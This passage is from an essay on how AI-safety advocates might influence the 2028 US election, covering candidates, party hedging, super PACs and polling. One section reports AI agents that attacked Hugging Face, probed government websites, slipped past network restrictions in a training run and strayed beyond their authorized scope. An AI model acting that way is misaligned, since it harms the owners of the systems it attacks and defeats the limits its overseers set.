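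This record is at least as consistent with a persistently high risk as with a recurring mistake. But if the risk is persistent, there is no special reason to prioritise 2028 over 2032. Advocates would do better to build a lasting political organisation that learns from each election than to drop their other work every four years. Herd's case for concentrating on 2028 in particular holds only if a critical period is more likely in the 2029–2033 term than in the terms on either side.

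### What the likely candidates have said and done about AI

No one had officially entered the race by early December 2026, according to Womenz Mag's *Jon Ossoff leading Kamala Harris to become Dems' 2028 presidential candidate* (2026). Most of the likely candidates have some record on AI, and a commenter under Herd's post collected much of it in August.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in 2023 that future AI could cause "catastrophic political destabilization" and cybersecurity threats, but might also diagnose cancers and produce lifesaving drugs. The commenter adds that Ossoff has pressed the head of the White House science office to require screening of DNA orders, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help. Ossoff also voted against the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, but so did almost every other senator, including Ted Cruz, who had championed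 it.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. In late May 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft policies for white-collar workers who might lose their jobs to AI, Quartz reported.

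McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York has joined Bernie Sanders in calling for a national moratorium on building data centres until strong regulations are in place. The commenter says her bill goes further and would ban the export of AI chips to any country and require a review of models before release. But she has called AI a bubble, and the commenter thinks she treats AI as one more example of corporate power. Herd replied that this might not matter much, since rules meant to protect jobs would probably slow progress towards dangerous AI too.

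On the Republican side, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". In 2026, he asked Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers in war. The commenter says Vance has read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control. Herd considers him strongly opposed to regulation, but notes that he has publicly changed his mind on several important issues.

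According to the commenter, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said almost nothing about AI by August 2026. The commenter expects him to favour chip controls because he has long criticised China. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed an AI bill of rights and limits on data centres for his state in December 2025, and has opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. DeSantis and Vance might therefore disagree openly about AI in a Republican primary.

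The table shows how prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, rated these six before and after the midterms. The nomination odds come from Polymarket. The August figures are from Polymarket's *Democratic Presidential Nominee 2028*, and the earlier ones for Vance and Rubio are from Stevenson's *JD Vance and Marco Rubio Are Both Losing Ground in 2028 Race* (2026). The later figures are from Croft and Sommerlad's *Midterm earthquake shakes up Republican and Democratic races for 2028 presidency* and their companion article, *DeSantis in unlikely surge as Republican maneuvers begin over presidential runs*. Both DeSantis figures are from Sharma's *Vice President J.D. Vance's 2028 presidential odds take a hit*. The last column gives odds from Kalshi, a rival market, as reported in Blaze Media's *Who's running in 2028?* (2026).

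| Likely candidate | Nomination odds before the midterms | Nomination odds just after | Odds of winning the presidency, reported 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff (D) | 15.8% (27 August) | 28% | 20% |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | 20.9% (27 August) | 14% | 9.6% |
| Gavin Newsom (D) | 14.6% (27 August) | No figure found | 8.4% |
| JD Vance (R) | About 53% (3 September) | 34% | 13% |
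| Marco Rubio (R) | 27.8% (3 August) | 17% | 9.4% |
| Ron DeSantis (R) | About 3% (just before the results) | 15.5% | 6.2% |

By 23 November, combined odds from five markets gave Vance a 27.5% chance of winning the Republican nomination, Rubio 22.7% and DeSantis 14.8% (Az Joe, 2026, *2028 Republican Nominee odds*). An Emerson College poll of voters released on 19 November instead had Rubio ahead among Republicans, with 44%. Among Democrats, Ossoff had 17%, Harris 16%, Ocasio-Cortez 15% and the former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg 14%.

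Several of these people may not run. Ossoff has pledged to serve his full Senate term, Vance said in October that there was "of course" a chance he would not run, and Rubio has said he would not run against Vance.

### How to influence a primary, and by when

Herd left strategy out of his post, but in the comments he said he mainly had in mind taking the arguments to candidates who could already win and showing them how the issue could help their campaigns. The best time for this is before they commit to a position on AI. The DNC plans five primary debates in 2027 and seven in 2028. A campaign will want an answer on AI before the first debate, and a candidate who has given that answer on television can't easily change it. By the summer of 2028, only the two nominees will be left to persuade, and they will have much less time to listen.

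Another commenter doubted that persuasion would achieve much. Any successful politician, he wrote, has met many groups who believe their issue matters most, and has learned to ignore them. He advised advocates to start with harms that have already happened and that the particular politician cares about. For example, he would tell Republican lawyers who oppose racial preferences that employers could use AI to hide illegal discrimination in hiring. This approach might get advocates a meeting, but it could also leave a candidate with a policy on hiring software and no view on whether a company may train a system it cannot control.

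Advocates can supply advisers and policy drafts for longer. Campaigns hire small policy staffs at the start, nominees start planning a transition before the election, and a president-elect has to fill many posts quickly. Someone who advised a losing candidate can also move to the winner's team. Herd expects that even a candidate who takes up AI only to win votes will hire people who understand it, and that sincerely worried staff will influence their employer. The practical deadline for a draft executive order is around the inauguration, but a newcomer who arrives then will compete with people who have worked for the candidate since 2027.

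Backing an outsider requires the earliest start. *Draft Moskovitz* proposes Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, as a candidate for the Democratic nomination. The post doubts that lobbying will be enough, citing a study in which it took 3.5 lobbyists for a new proposal to offset one against it. It argues that even if Moskovitz lost, he could draw attention to AI safety, build a political network and bargain with the eventual nominee, perhaps for control of AI policy in the next administration. It also admits that Moskovitz's wealth could be a liability in a Democratic primary.

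A candidate needs delegates to bargain with, and Democratic rules have generally given none to anyone who wins less than 15% of the vote in a state or district. Sanders won more than 1,000 delegates in 2020, and Joe Biden then agreed to write joint policy recommendations with him. Andrew Yang, a businessman who ran that year on a universal basic income, won none. His idea spread, but it was six years before Newsom ordered officials, in May 2026, to study a variant of it. That is probably too slow for anyone who expects transformative AI by 2033. Filing deadlines for the early primaries usually fall in the autumn of the year before, so an outsider would need staff, money and some public profile well before the end of 2027.

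Of these approaches, persuading and advising the leading candidates looks the most promising. The six people in the table had a combined 67% chance of becoming president at Kalshi's November odds, so a small group of advocates who reached all six campaigns would probably have briefed the next president. This would be useful even if none of the candidates led a movement or shared Herd's fears about extinction.

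### Will voters, front-runners and promises cooperate?

A commenter on Herd's post objected that people do not choose a president based on AI. Polls show that few voters treat it as a leading issue, and he expected the economy and immigration to continue to matter more to them. He also thought that party leaders might choose the Democratic nominee themselves. Herd accepted that his post should have been more conditional. He doubted that AI would be among voters' top one or two concerns by the primaries, but said that their other concerns were so scattered that AI might catch up with immigration. That would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. He added that if party leaders did choose the nominee, advocates could try to convince those leaders instead.

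Others expect a larger shift. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, although he says it was a "total nonfactor" in 2024. He reasons that if AI capabilities keep doubling every four months, the best models by the election will be 250 times as capable as those of early 2026, and that voters will feel the disruption. In February 2026, Chaffetz made a similar prediction in *2028 election will be a referendum on our AI-dominated future* and complained that neither party had taken a clear position.

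The midterms are a reason for doubt. Voters had already seen the Fable directive and the Hugging Face breach, but Croft and Sommerlad attribute the Republican defeat to the war in Iran and the cost of living. Vance also blamed the war.

Herd compares the present with January 2020, when governments seemed unable to take Covid-19 seriously and then changed course within weeks. Opinion can move that fast. But Covid-19 disrupted almost everyone's life at about the same time, while AI incidents so far have directly affected few people. A sudden change in opinion would also have to come before the early primaries to influence the choice of nominees. If it came in the summer of 2028, advisers already working for the nominees would be in the best position to use it.

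The commenter who had collected the candidates' records objected that an unknown who was already convinced of the danger was unlikely to win, since markets gave a better than 80% chance that the next president would come from a group of 10 to 20 leading contenders. Herd agreed that recruiting such a person was a poor strategy, and the commenter agreed that two years gave the front-runners plenty of time to learn about AI and develop new policies. Market odds since then suggest that the front-runners' order is far from fixed, so advocates who choose a single favourite now will probably choose wrong. DeSantis' chance of the nomination rose about fivefold as the midterm results came in, while Vance's fell by about half between early September and late November.

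The last objection is that candidates may say whatever polls well and abandon it in office. Herd replies that people tend to come to believe what they say in public, especially if they had no firm view before, and that the advisers candidates hire will push them the same way. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

Trump kept his campaign promise to revoke Biden's AI order on his first day. He had called the prospect of "super-duper AI" "alarming and scary", according to Hammond, but his administration resisted rules for AI developers. His specific promise about something he could do alone was a better guide to his actions than his expression of worry. One politician's record is limited evidence, but it gives a reason to ask candidates in 2027 for commitments they could carry out alone. For example, they could promise to restore the reporting duty that Biden based on the Defense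 Production Act in their first week in office.

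## The case for hedging across parties

The advocates who recommended working with the Trump administration in January 2025 also gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026, a 20% chance of winning the Senate that year and a 50% chance of winning the presidency in 2028. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026.

An event with a 20% probability should happen one time in five, so one surprise does not prove that the 20% estimate was wrong. Republicans themselves began 2026 seeing little risk to their 53–47 Senate majority, NPR reported. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that they then lost seats in several states that Trump had carried comfortably, including South Carolina, which he had won by 18 points.

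The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The two congressional forecasts score 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% to both questions. Two closely linked results are too few to judge a forecaster on. But anyone who had ignored Senate Democrats because of that 20% forecast would now have no relationship with the people who will run the Senate's committees from January.

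Hedging across parties means dividing money, effort and relationships between them so that some influence remains whichever party wins. Supporters think nobody can predict who will control the government well enough to justify leaving one party out, but they still have to decide how much to give each.

### How to divide the effort

Suppose party A has a probability p of governing during the critical period, and party B governs otherwise. An advocate puts a share x of all available effort into A and the rest into B, and gets nothing for effort spent on the party that ends up out of power. Suppose also that influence grows with the square root of effort, so that a quarter of the effort buys half the influence. This is a simple way to describe diminishing returns: the first briefing teaches a senator's staff much more than the tenth. The advocate's expected influence is then

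p√x + (1 − p)√(1 − x)

This is highest when shifting a little effort from one party to the other no longer gains anything, which happens when p/√x = (1 − p)/√(1 − x). Solving for x gives the best share for party A:

x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The table shows the advocate's expected influence for four values of p, as a percentage of what it would have been had they put everything into the party that ends up governing.

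| Chance that A governs | Best share for A | Influence from the best split | Influence from putting everything into A | Influence from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| 60% | 69% | 72% | 60% | 71% |
| 70% | 84% | 76% | 70% | 71% |
| 80% | 94% | 82% | 80% | 71% |

An even split yields 71% whichever party wins, so it beats putting everything into the favourite unless the favourite's chance of winning is above 71%. When the race is close, the exact shares hardly matter. If the favourite has a 60% chance, the best split does about one percentage point better than an even split and 12 points better than backing the favourite alone. Advocates who disagree about whether the Democrats have a 50% or a 60% chance in 2028 can therefore agree on much the same plan.

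The formula works less well when the odds are lopsided and wrong. Someone who accepted the 20% odds in January 2025 would have put only 6% of their Senate effort into Democrats, leaving them with 24% of the possible influence over the new majority, compared with 71% from an even split. An advocate who suspects the published odds are overconfident should therefore lean towards equal shares.

Here, p is the chance that a party governs when the critical decisions are made, which is different from its chance of winning in 2028. If those decisions come before January 2029, a Republican president will make many of them regardless of polling for the 2028 election.

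### Entry costs, retaliation and waiting

The square-root assumption implies that even a small effort achieves something, but in Washington a small effort may achieve nothing. An organisation might need to hire a former Republican staffer whom Republican offices trust before they return its calls, and a former Democratic staffer for the Democrats. Suppose each hire costs $300,000, the organisation has $1 million, and party A has a 60% chance of governing. If the square-root assumption holds for the money left after hiring, working with only A is better once the entry cost for each party exceeds about 24% of the budget. Each hire here takes 30%, so the organisation should make one hire and work only with A. If A's chance is 70%, the threshold falls to about 13%.

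A funder with $20 million would face the same entry costs and could easily pay both. Small organisations should therefore usually specialise, and hedging is mainly a job for large funders and for the movement as a whole.

Hedging can also anger the people it is meant to win over. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates. It launched in August 2025, promising to back AI-friendly Democrats and Republicans, according to Fortune (2025). Its founders had not consulted the White House, which worried that the group might help Democrats regain seats. That autumn, a White House official told NBC News that donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world".

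Critics on the left also objected. In an April 2026 letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, a coalition urged several House Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. The coalition cited Leading the Future's connections to the Trump administration and its support for preempting state AI laws.

Allies of Trump also started their own group, Innovation Council Action, which the White House adviser David Sacks championed. It launched in March 2026 with plans to spend more than $100 million on candidates who favoured deregulation, according to *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (Macias, 2026). A loyal group like this avoids retaliation from the president but has few allies if his party loses. It arrived too late for the fiercest primaries, as Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's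 $100m AI push?* noted.

Hedging can be a mistake if politicians retaliate against it. Suppose party A has a 60% chance of governing, and its politicians punish any organisation that also helps party B. In the model, a single organisation does better to work only with A if those politicians withdraw more than about a quarter of the influence they would otherwise have given it. Two separate organisations, each working with one party, can avoid this penalty if politicians believe they are separate.

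Another option is to wait until there are fewer people to influence. Suppose each party has three plausible presidential nominees and all six people are equally likely to win. Dividing the effort equally among them would yield 41% of the possible influence. Waiting until the parties have chosen their nominees, then dividing the effort equally between those two, would yield 71% if late effort worked as well as early effort. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if late effort is at least 58% as effective as early effort.

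Money for advertising might keep much of its value until the summer of 2028, but an offer of policy advice probably would not. This suggests getting to know both parties early and saving some of the money for later.

### Leicht's proposal for many organisations

Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, developed the idea of separate organisations in *The Flood* in July 2026. He expected many employees of AI companies to become very rich within months, when their companies went public. A good number of them care about AI safety and would want to spend money on politics. He feared they would find only a handful of organisations to give it to, nearly all using the same tactics.

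His main example is a discussion draft that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in June 2026, shortly before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and funded the government's AI standards centre. In return, it would have preempted many state laws on AI development. Leicht liked the draft and admits that this influences his view. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements left out the draft's safety benefits and linked preemption to murders and school shootings.

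Leicht thinks these groups made two reasonable bets. They expected public concern to bring them a better deal later, and they had joined a very broad alliance to defeat the moratorium on state laws in 2025. Child safety groups and labour unions in that alliance would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI. But a politician who cares about catastrophic risk and disagrees with the alliance on other matters might conclude that any new idea will earn "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it".

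He therefore wants many safety organisations, each credible to a different political camp. He describes three candidates who might come to care about the most capable models, and no single organisation could work with all of them. The first is on the unorthodox right and would listen to a donor worried about AI safety, unless that donor came from the Democratic establishment. The second is a moderate who likes the technology industry and might accept narrow rules for frontier AI, but wouldn't want to be seen with the usual supporters of regulation. The third is a left-wing populist who would gladly talk about AI's dangers but would refuse to deal with groups tied to AI companies.

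Splitting the field between a Democratic and a Republican group, as the formula does, would still miss most of these people. The camps differ over more than party, so Leicht's version of hedging needs more than two organisations, and they have to disagree with each other in public. He welcomes these conflicts because he thinks the movement has no settled demand and no proven message, so a consolidated campaign could succeed in Congress and still produce a bad policy.

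Leicht also expects many small efforts to provoke less opposition than one large one. Alex Bores, an author of New York's main AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent a little over half as much against him as the rival Public First network spent for him. Leicht concludes that opponents can cancel a focused effort with a fraction of the money. This is weak evidence, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had been the presumptive nominee from the start. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

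A new organisation in Washington needs a track record, senior staff whom politicians already trust, and months of testing messages in polls. So Leicht thinks work must start very soon if these organisations are to be ready for 2027 and the primaries. He thinks a fund that merely pools donations and looks for candidates at the last minute will fail. He advises future donors to say now what they will pay for. Established foundations could meanwhile pay for the first staff. He accepts that recruiting experienced operatives means letting them make their own tactical decisions.

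### The argument for one consolidated effort

Leicht also reports the view of people who want a single organisation with one strategy. They expect Democrats to be the party that regulates technology, and they think no Democrat can win an election or build a majority against unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. They conclude that donors should support the existing coalition, because funding an unorthodox conservative group would weaken it and win few votes.

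Leicht replies that this overrates what extra money can do in a fierce contest. Political spending has two separate aims, to make politicians care about AI safety and to get them elected. Making them care is fairly cheap, because an organisation needs a message that suits the politician and enough support to make it worth the politician's while to stick to it when industry spends against it. Getting them elected is expensive and uncertain, as the Bores campaign found. Leicht would therefore fund efforts to make politicians in every camp care about AI safety before spending much on getting any of them elected.

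The two sides disagree about how returns change with the amount spent. Leicht's reply fits the square-root assumption, in which the first money spent does the most good per dollar. The consolidators' view is closer to the case with a high entry cost, where support below a certain size achieves nothing. Both could be right about different goals, because a senator might sponsor a hearing after a few good briefings but defy the party leadership only with the backing of a powerful coalition.

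Events since July partly support each side. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act drops most of the preemption, so the groups that held out for a better text were right to expect one, although their advertisements may have mattered less than other pressures, including the election result. But the revision may lose the bill Republican votes, which it still needs in the Senate. Leicht's organisations would be most useful for finding those votes.

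The consolidators have a stronger case if the aim is to elect a president who will act alone. A sincerely worried Democrat who took office in January 2029 could use existing powers over AI companies without any Republican votes. A coalition that had backed that candidate early would have more influence than a dozen small groups, but it would have very little if a Republican won.

### How the AI super PACs hedge

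Both large AI networks already have a separate arm for each party. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists a nonprofit called Public First Action, the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, the Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and a third PAC that supports both as parts of the network. Carson leads the Democratic PAC and Stewart the Republican one, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

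Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported in February that the network asks candidates of both parties to fill in the same questionnaire, on topics such as transparency, child protection, national security risks and the balance between federal and state rules. Its advertising is less uniform. The nonprofit's first advertisement praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, for a children's online safety bill and the TRUMP America AI Act. In the New York primary, its Democratic arm backed Bores, who had written the kind of state law that Trump wants to override.

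The split of money between the Republican and Democratic committees has depended more on individual races than on any estimate of who will govern. At the end of March 2026, the Republican committee had about $1.3 million and the Democratic one about $1 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Over the next three months, which included the Bores race, the Democratic committee received nearly $10 million from the affiliated nonprofit. The Democratic committee ended June with about $1.3 million and the Republican committee with nearly $315,000, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

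Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. In their first advertisements, in December 2025, American Mission praised a Texas candidate as a "Trump conservative" without mentioning AI directly, while Think Big attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI at state level. The network also endorsed Democrats who partly disagreed with it. Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres had all said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

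Both networks resemble Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) writes that Fairshake raises a very large fund, punishes candidates who oppose what the industry wants, and supports allies or potential allies in both parties. He found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan reports that Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

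Safe seats solve part of the forecasting problem. Nobody could say in 2025 which party would control the Senate in 2027, but many House districts were almost certain to go to a particular party. A group that helps the likely winners in both parties' safe seats will know members of the majority whichever party wins it. This approach does little for a group that wants to change who wins, and members may not feel much gratitude for help with races that were never in doubt.

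Separate committees did not convince everyone that Leading the Future was neutral. Its founding donors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million during the cycle, mainly to Republicans, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to Miller and colleagues. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. He then started his own effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Politicians can read donation records, so a committee for each party offers limited protection when the same few people pay for both. Public First has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Axios reported that Anthropic had given $20 million of the more than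 $80 million that Public First's nonprofit had raised by the end of June.

### Why interest groups give to both parties

Political scientists distinguish two reasons for giving to campaigns. Some donors want to change who wins, so they give to candidates who share their views in close races. Others want access to whoever holds power, so they give to likely winners in both parties. Most of the evidence about the second motive comes from ordinary PACs, which may give limited sums directly to candidates.

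Gary Cox and Eric Magar studied what happened when Republicans took the House in 1994. In a 1999 article they estimated that belonging to the majority was worth about $36,000 per member in donations from corporate and trade PACs. Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall compared parties that barely won a seat with parties that barely lost one. They reported in 2014 that holding the seat raised a party's share of later donations by 20 to 25 percentage points. Most of the increase came from groups seeking access, especially in heavily regulated industries.

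Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donations bring access in an experiment published in 2016. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local supporters, and told a randomly chosen subset of the offices that these supporters were donors. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the supporters were donors. The experiment is good evidence that donors get more meetings, but the researchers did not measure whether the donors changed anyone's vote.

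Business groups therefore hedge by moving much of their money to the new majority after an election, rather than dividing it in advance according to the odds, as the formula does. This works well for a company that expects to deal with Congress for decades and can tolerate a slow first year. It would work badly in the October 2028 case, where the critical decisions might come before a new donor had met the new president's staff. The research also applies only partly to super PACs, which cannot give money directly to a member and have to hope that the member notices their advertising.

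### Laws that need both parties at once

Advocates need both Democrats and Republicans to pass legislation in 2027 and 2028, because of the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto. The formula doesn't account for this, since it treats the second party only as insurance against the first one losing. Suppose instead that influence over a bill is the product of influence over each party, √x × √(1 − x), where x is the share of spending on one party. The best split is then half and half, whatever each party's odds of winning, and spending everything on one party achieves nothing.

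Opponents of a law have an easier task because they can stop it in either chamber or at the president's desk. NDTV Profit makes this point about Leading the Future, whose access to lawmakers may help it block or weaken legislation even if few of them share its views. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, advised anyone serious about regulation to "focus on a broad coalition", because no bill can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He has an interest in making regulation sound difficult, but he is right about the 60 votes.

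In 2025, an advocate whose group had lobbied Congress for AI safety laws recommended endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. He also recommended hiring staff from both parties, asking them whether a message sounds neutral, and checking that open letters don't insult either side. People from very progressive places such as Berkeley may not notice how partisan they sound, but he thought about four hours of training per person would usually fix this.

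He blamed the neglect of this rule for some of the movement's trouble with Republicans. Safety advocates had pressed for Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which by its nature had no Republican sponsor. He thought the order reduced catastrophic risk only slightly and made later laws harder to pass. Others in the discussion disagreed about how much harm it had done. One argued that it had created lasting Republican opposition to something previously neutral, while another thought the opposition was weak and easy to overcome. A third defended the order because it had made safety testing more visible when Congress seemed unlikely to act.

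That defence is strongest for people who expect transformative AI soon. A rule that requires sponsors from both parties gives either party a veto, and waiting for a Republican sponsor could use up the time that remains. Advocates could apply the rule to laws, which need votes from both parties anyway, and make exceptions for executive action in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act meets the rule because its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would fail it if she lost Obernolte and found no other Republican, even though the new text is stronger on dangerous AI research.

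### When hedging fails

Hedging works badly when the two parties want opposite things, and preemption is the clearest example. Many Republicans will accept federal safety rules only in exchange for fewer state laws, and many Democrats refuse that exchange. One organisation cannot promise both outcomes. Two could each support one, but Congress will pass at most one version of the bill, so their donors might end up paying for campaigns that cancel each other out. Chip controls are better suited to hedging because members of both parties already support them. A funder should therefore choose which issues to hedge on before dividing money between the parties.

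Hedging also fails when an organisation spreads its support so thinly that no politician feels indebted to it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Both winners may still talk to the group, but its spending did not secure their agreement.

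Advocates of AI safety faced a version of this problem after Trump returned to office. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, argued that Republicans associated safety policy with Democrats closely enough to punish it, while Democrats cared too little about it to enact it when they next won. He dismissed the popular remedy of renaming it "AI security", because politicians would soon notice the same people asking for the same things. Advocates had also added secure data centres and tighter export controls to their requests, but this had not removed the association with Democrats. Leicht wrote that "bipartisan fit has to be bought", meaning that advocates would have to give up some of what they wanted.

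He also doubted that both parties would quietly pass safety rules while the public was focused on other issues. That can happen with proposals that impose little burden, but a burdensome one gives either party a reason to publicize it and campaign against it.

This diagnosis is partly out of date. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and many Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. Democrats may now care enough to act, although much of their campaign was about data centres, jobs and the power of billionaires, and a party could satisfy voters on all of these without regulating frontier models. The situation among Republicans looks worse. Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, so both networks will have fewer Republican allies in office in January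 than they funded.

Donors who seek access would normally move their money to the new majority. If safety advocates do the same, they will add support where a bill already has most of its votes and neglect the Republican senators it still needs.

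## The case for giving elections little weight, or keeping AI out of them

Lobbying incumbents, backing candidates and hedging between parties all rely on elected officials making the decisions that matter. Some people expect AI companies to take the decisive steps, whoever is president. Others think voters will choose candidates for reasons unrelated to AI, so a campaign about AI will change few results. Still others worry that such a campaign would get plenty of attention and make AI safety one party's cause. Someone who expects companies to decide might work at one, while someone who fears a partisan fight would still lobby Congress, but quietly.

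### Companies may act before the government does

In the October 2028 case, the company's executives could start using the new system to design its successor as soon as they finished testing it. They wouldn't need a licence, and officials might not know the system existed. By the time anyone briefed the president, the company might already have settled some of the questions he would want to decide.

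In 2026, companies took large steps that no law required. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after finding that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The pause covered reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. In late September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

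The companies did have reasons to fear the government. In June it had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. The Hugging Face breach had already prompted the kill switch bill, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the leading AI companies. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's September pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

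But the pauses also followed failures that the companies needed to fix under any government. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run had slipped past network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. Trump was pressing against a slowdown, saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". OpenAI also had investors to reassure, since it was seeking at least $30 billion. The timing is consistent with the failures causing the pauses and the threat of investigation making the companies act faster and more publicly. Outsiders can't confirm this without the companies' internal records.

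Even if fear of the government played no part, these pauses only weakly support leaving the decisions to companies. Those with a known length lasted only weeks. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. A company loses little by stopping for a month, but it may never catch up if it stops for a year while its rivals continue. In September, Dario Amodei called for coordination across the industry and between countries, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules three days earlier. Competitors who agree to limit their output also risk breaking antitrust law, so a long joint pause would probably need the government's help or at least its tolerance.

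The argument is more useful as a reminder that employees can influence a company from inside. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after the Bores race, amid heavy pushback from staff, NDTV Profit reports. Stopping a training run would be much harder than stopping a political donation, but a respected member of a safety team could influence the October 2028 decisions days before any presidential adviser heard about them.

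### Do voters choose on AI?

An issue's salience is how much it affects voters' choices, as distinct from what they think about it. Estimates of AI's salience in the midterms seem to conflict. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that only 21% named AI as a priority. Transformer's *Was this the AI election?*, from October 2026, concluded that AI was not deciding votes.

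Much of the gap between the two polls comes from their questions. The NBC question let people call one issue important without comparing it with others. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), voters rated 16 issues and could call all of them very important. On average, they gave about eight that rating. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% of voters calling it very important, while the economy ranked first, with 84%.

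Navigator's regular surveys are stricter about how many issues voters can choose. In *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (Navigator Research, 2025), voters chose the five issues on which they most want the president and Congress to focus. The list had 21 issues, so the average issue could get at most 24%, and in December 2025 it got about 22%. If Navigator's 21% for AI comes from this question, AI is a middling priority, which agrees fairly well with Pew's ranking.

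In an April 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The table shows all four results.

| Survey | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Say how much one issue mattered to their vote | 56% crucial or major |
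| Pew Research Center | Rate 16 issues | 44% very important |
| Navigator Research | Choose five issues from a long list | 21% |
| Punchbowl News | Congressional staff choose three issues for voters | 6% |

The NBC figure may be about data centres alone rather than AI in general. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes the same question that way, and reports that 23% of voters called data centres crucial and 33% called them a major factor.

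None of these questions can show whether AI changed anyone's vote, because a lifelong Democrat can call data centres crucial and vote as usual. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) came closer with an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot establish whether people opposed data centres before they chose a party. Some may have chosen a Democrat for other reasons and then adopted the candidate's view.

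The Economist compared places instead. People living within two kilometres of a data-centre site were about six percentage points more likely to support Democrats than people farther away, according to Talking Points Memo's *Data Centers*. The gap did not exist six months earlier, so long-standing political differences between these areas can't easily explain it. This is fairly good evidence that data centres changed some votes, though probably a small number nationally, since few Americans live that close to one. CBS News (2026) describes an election driven by the economy and rejection of Trump's policies.

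### Data centres and dangerous AI

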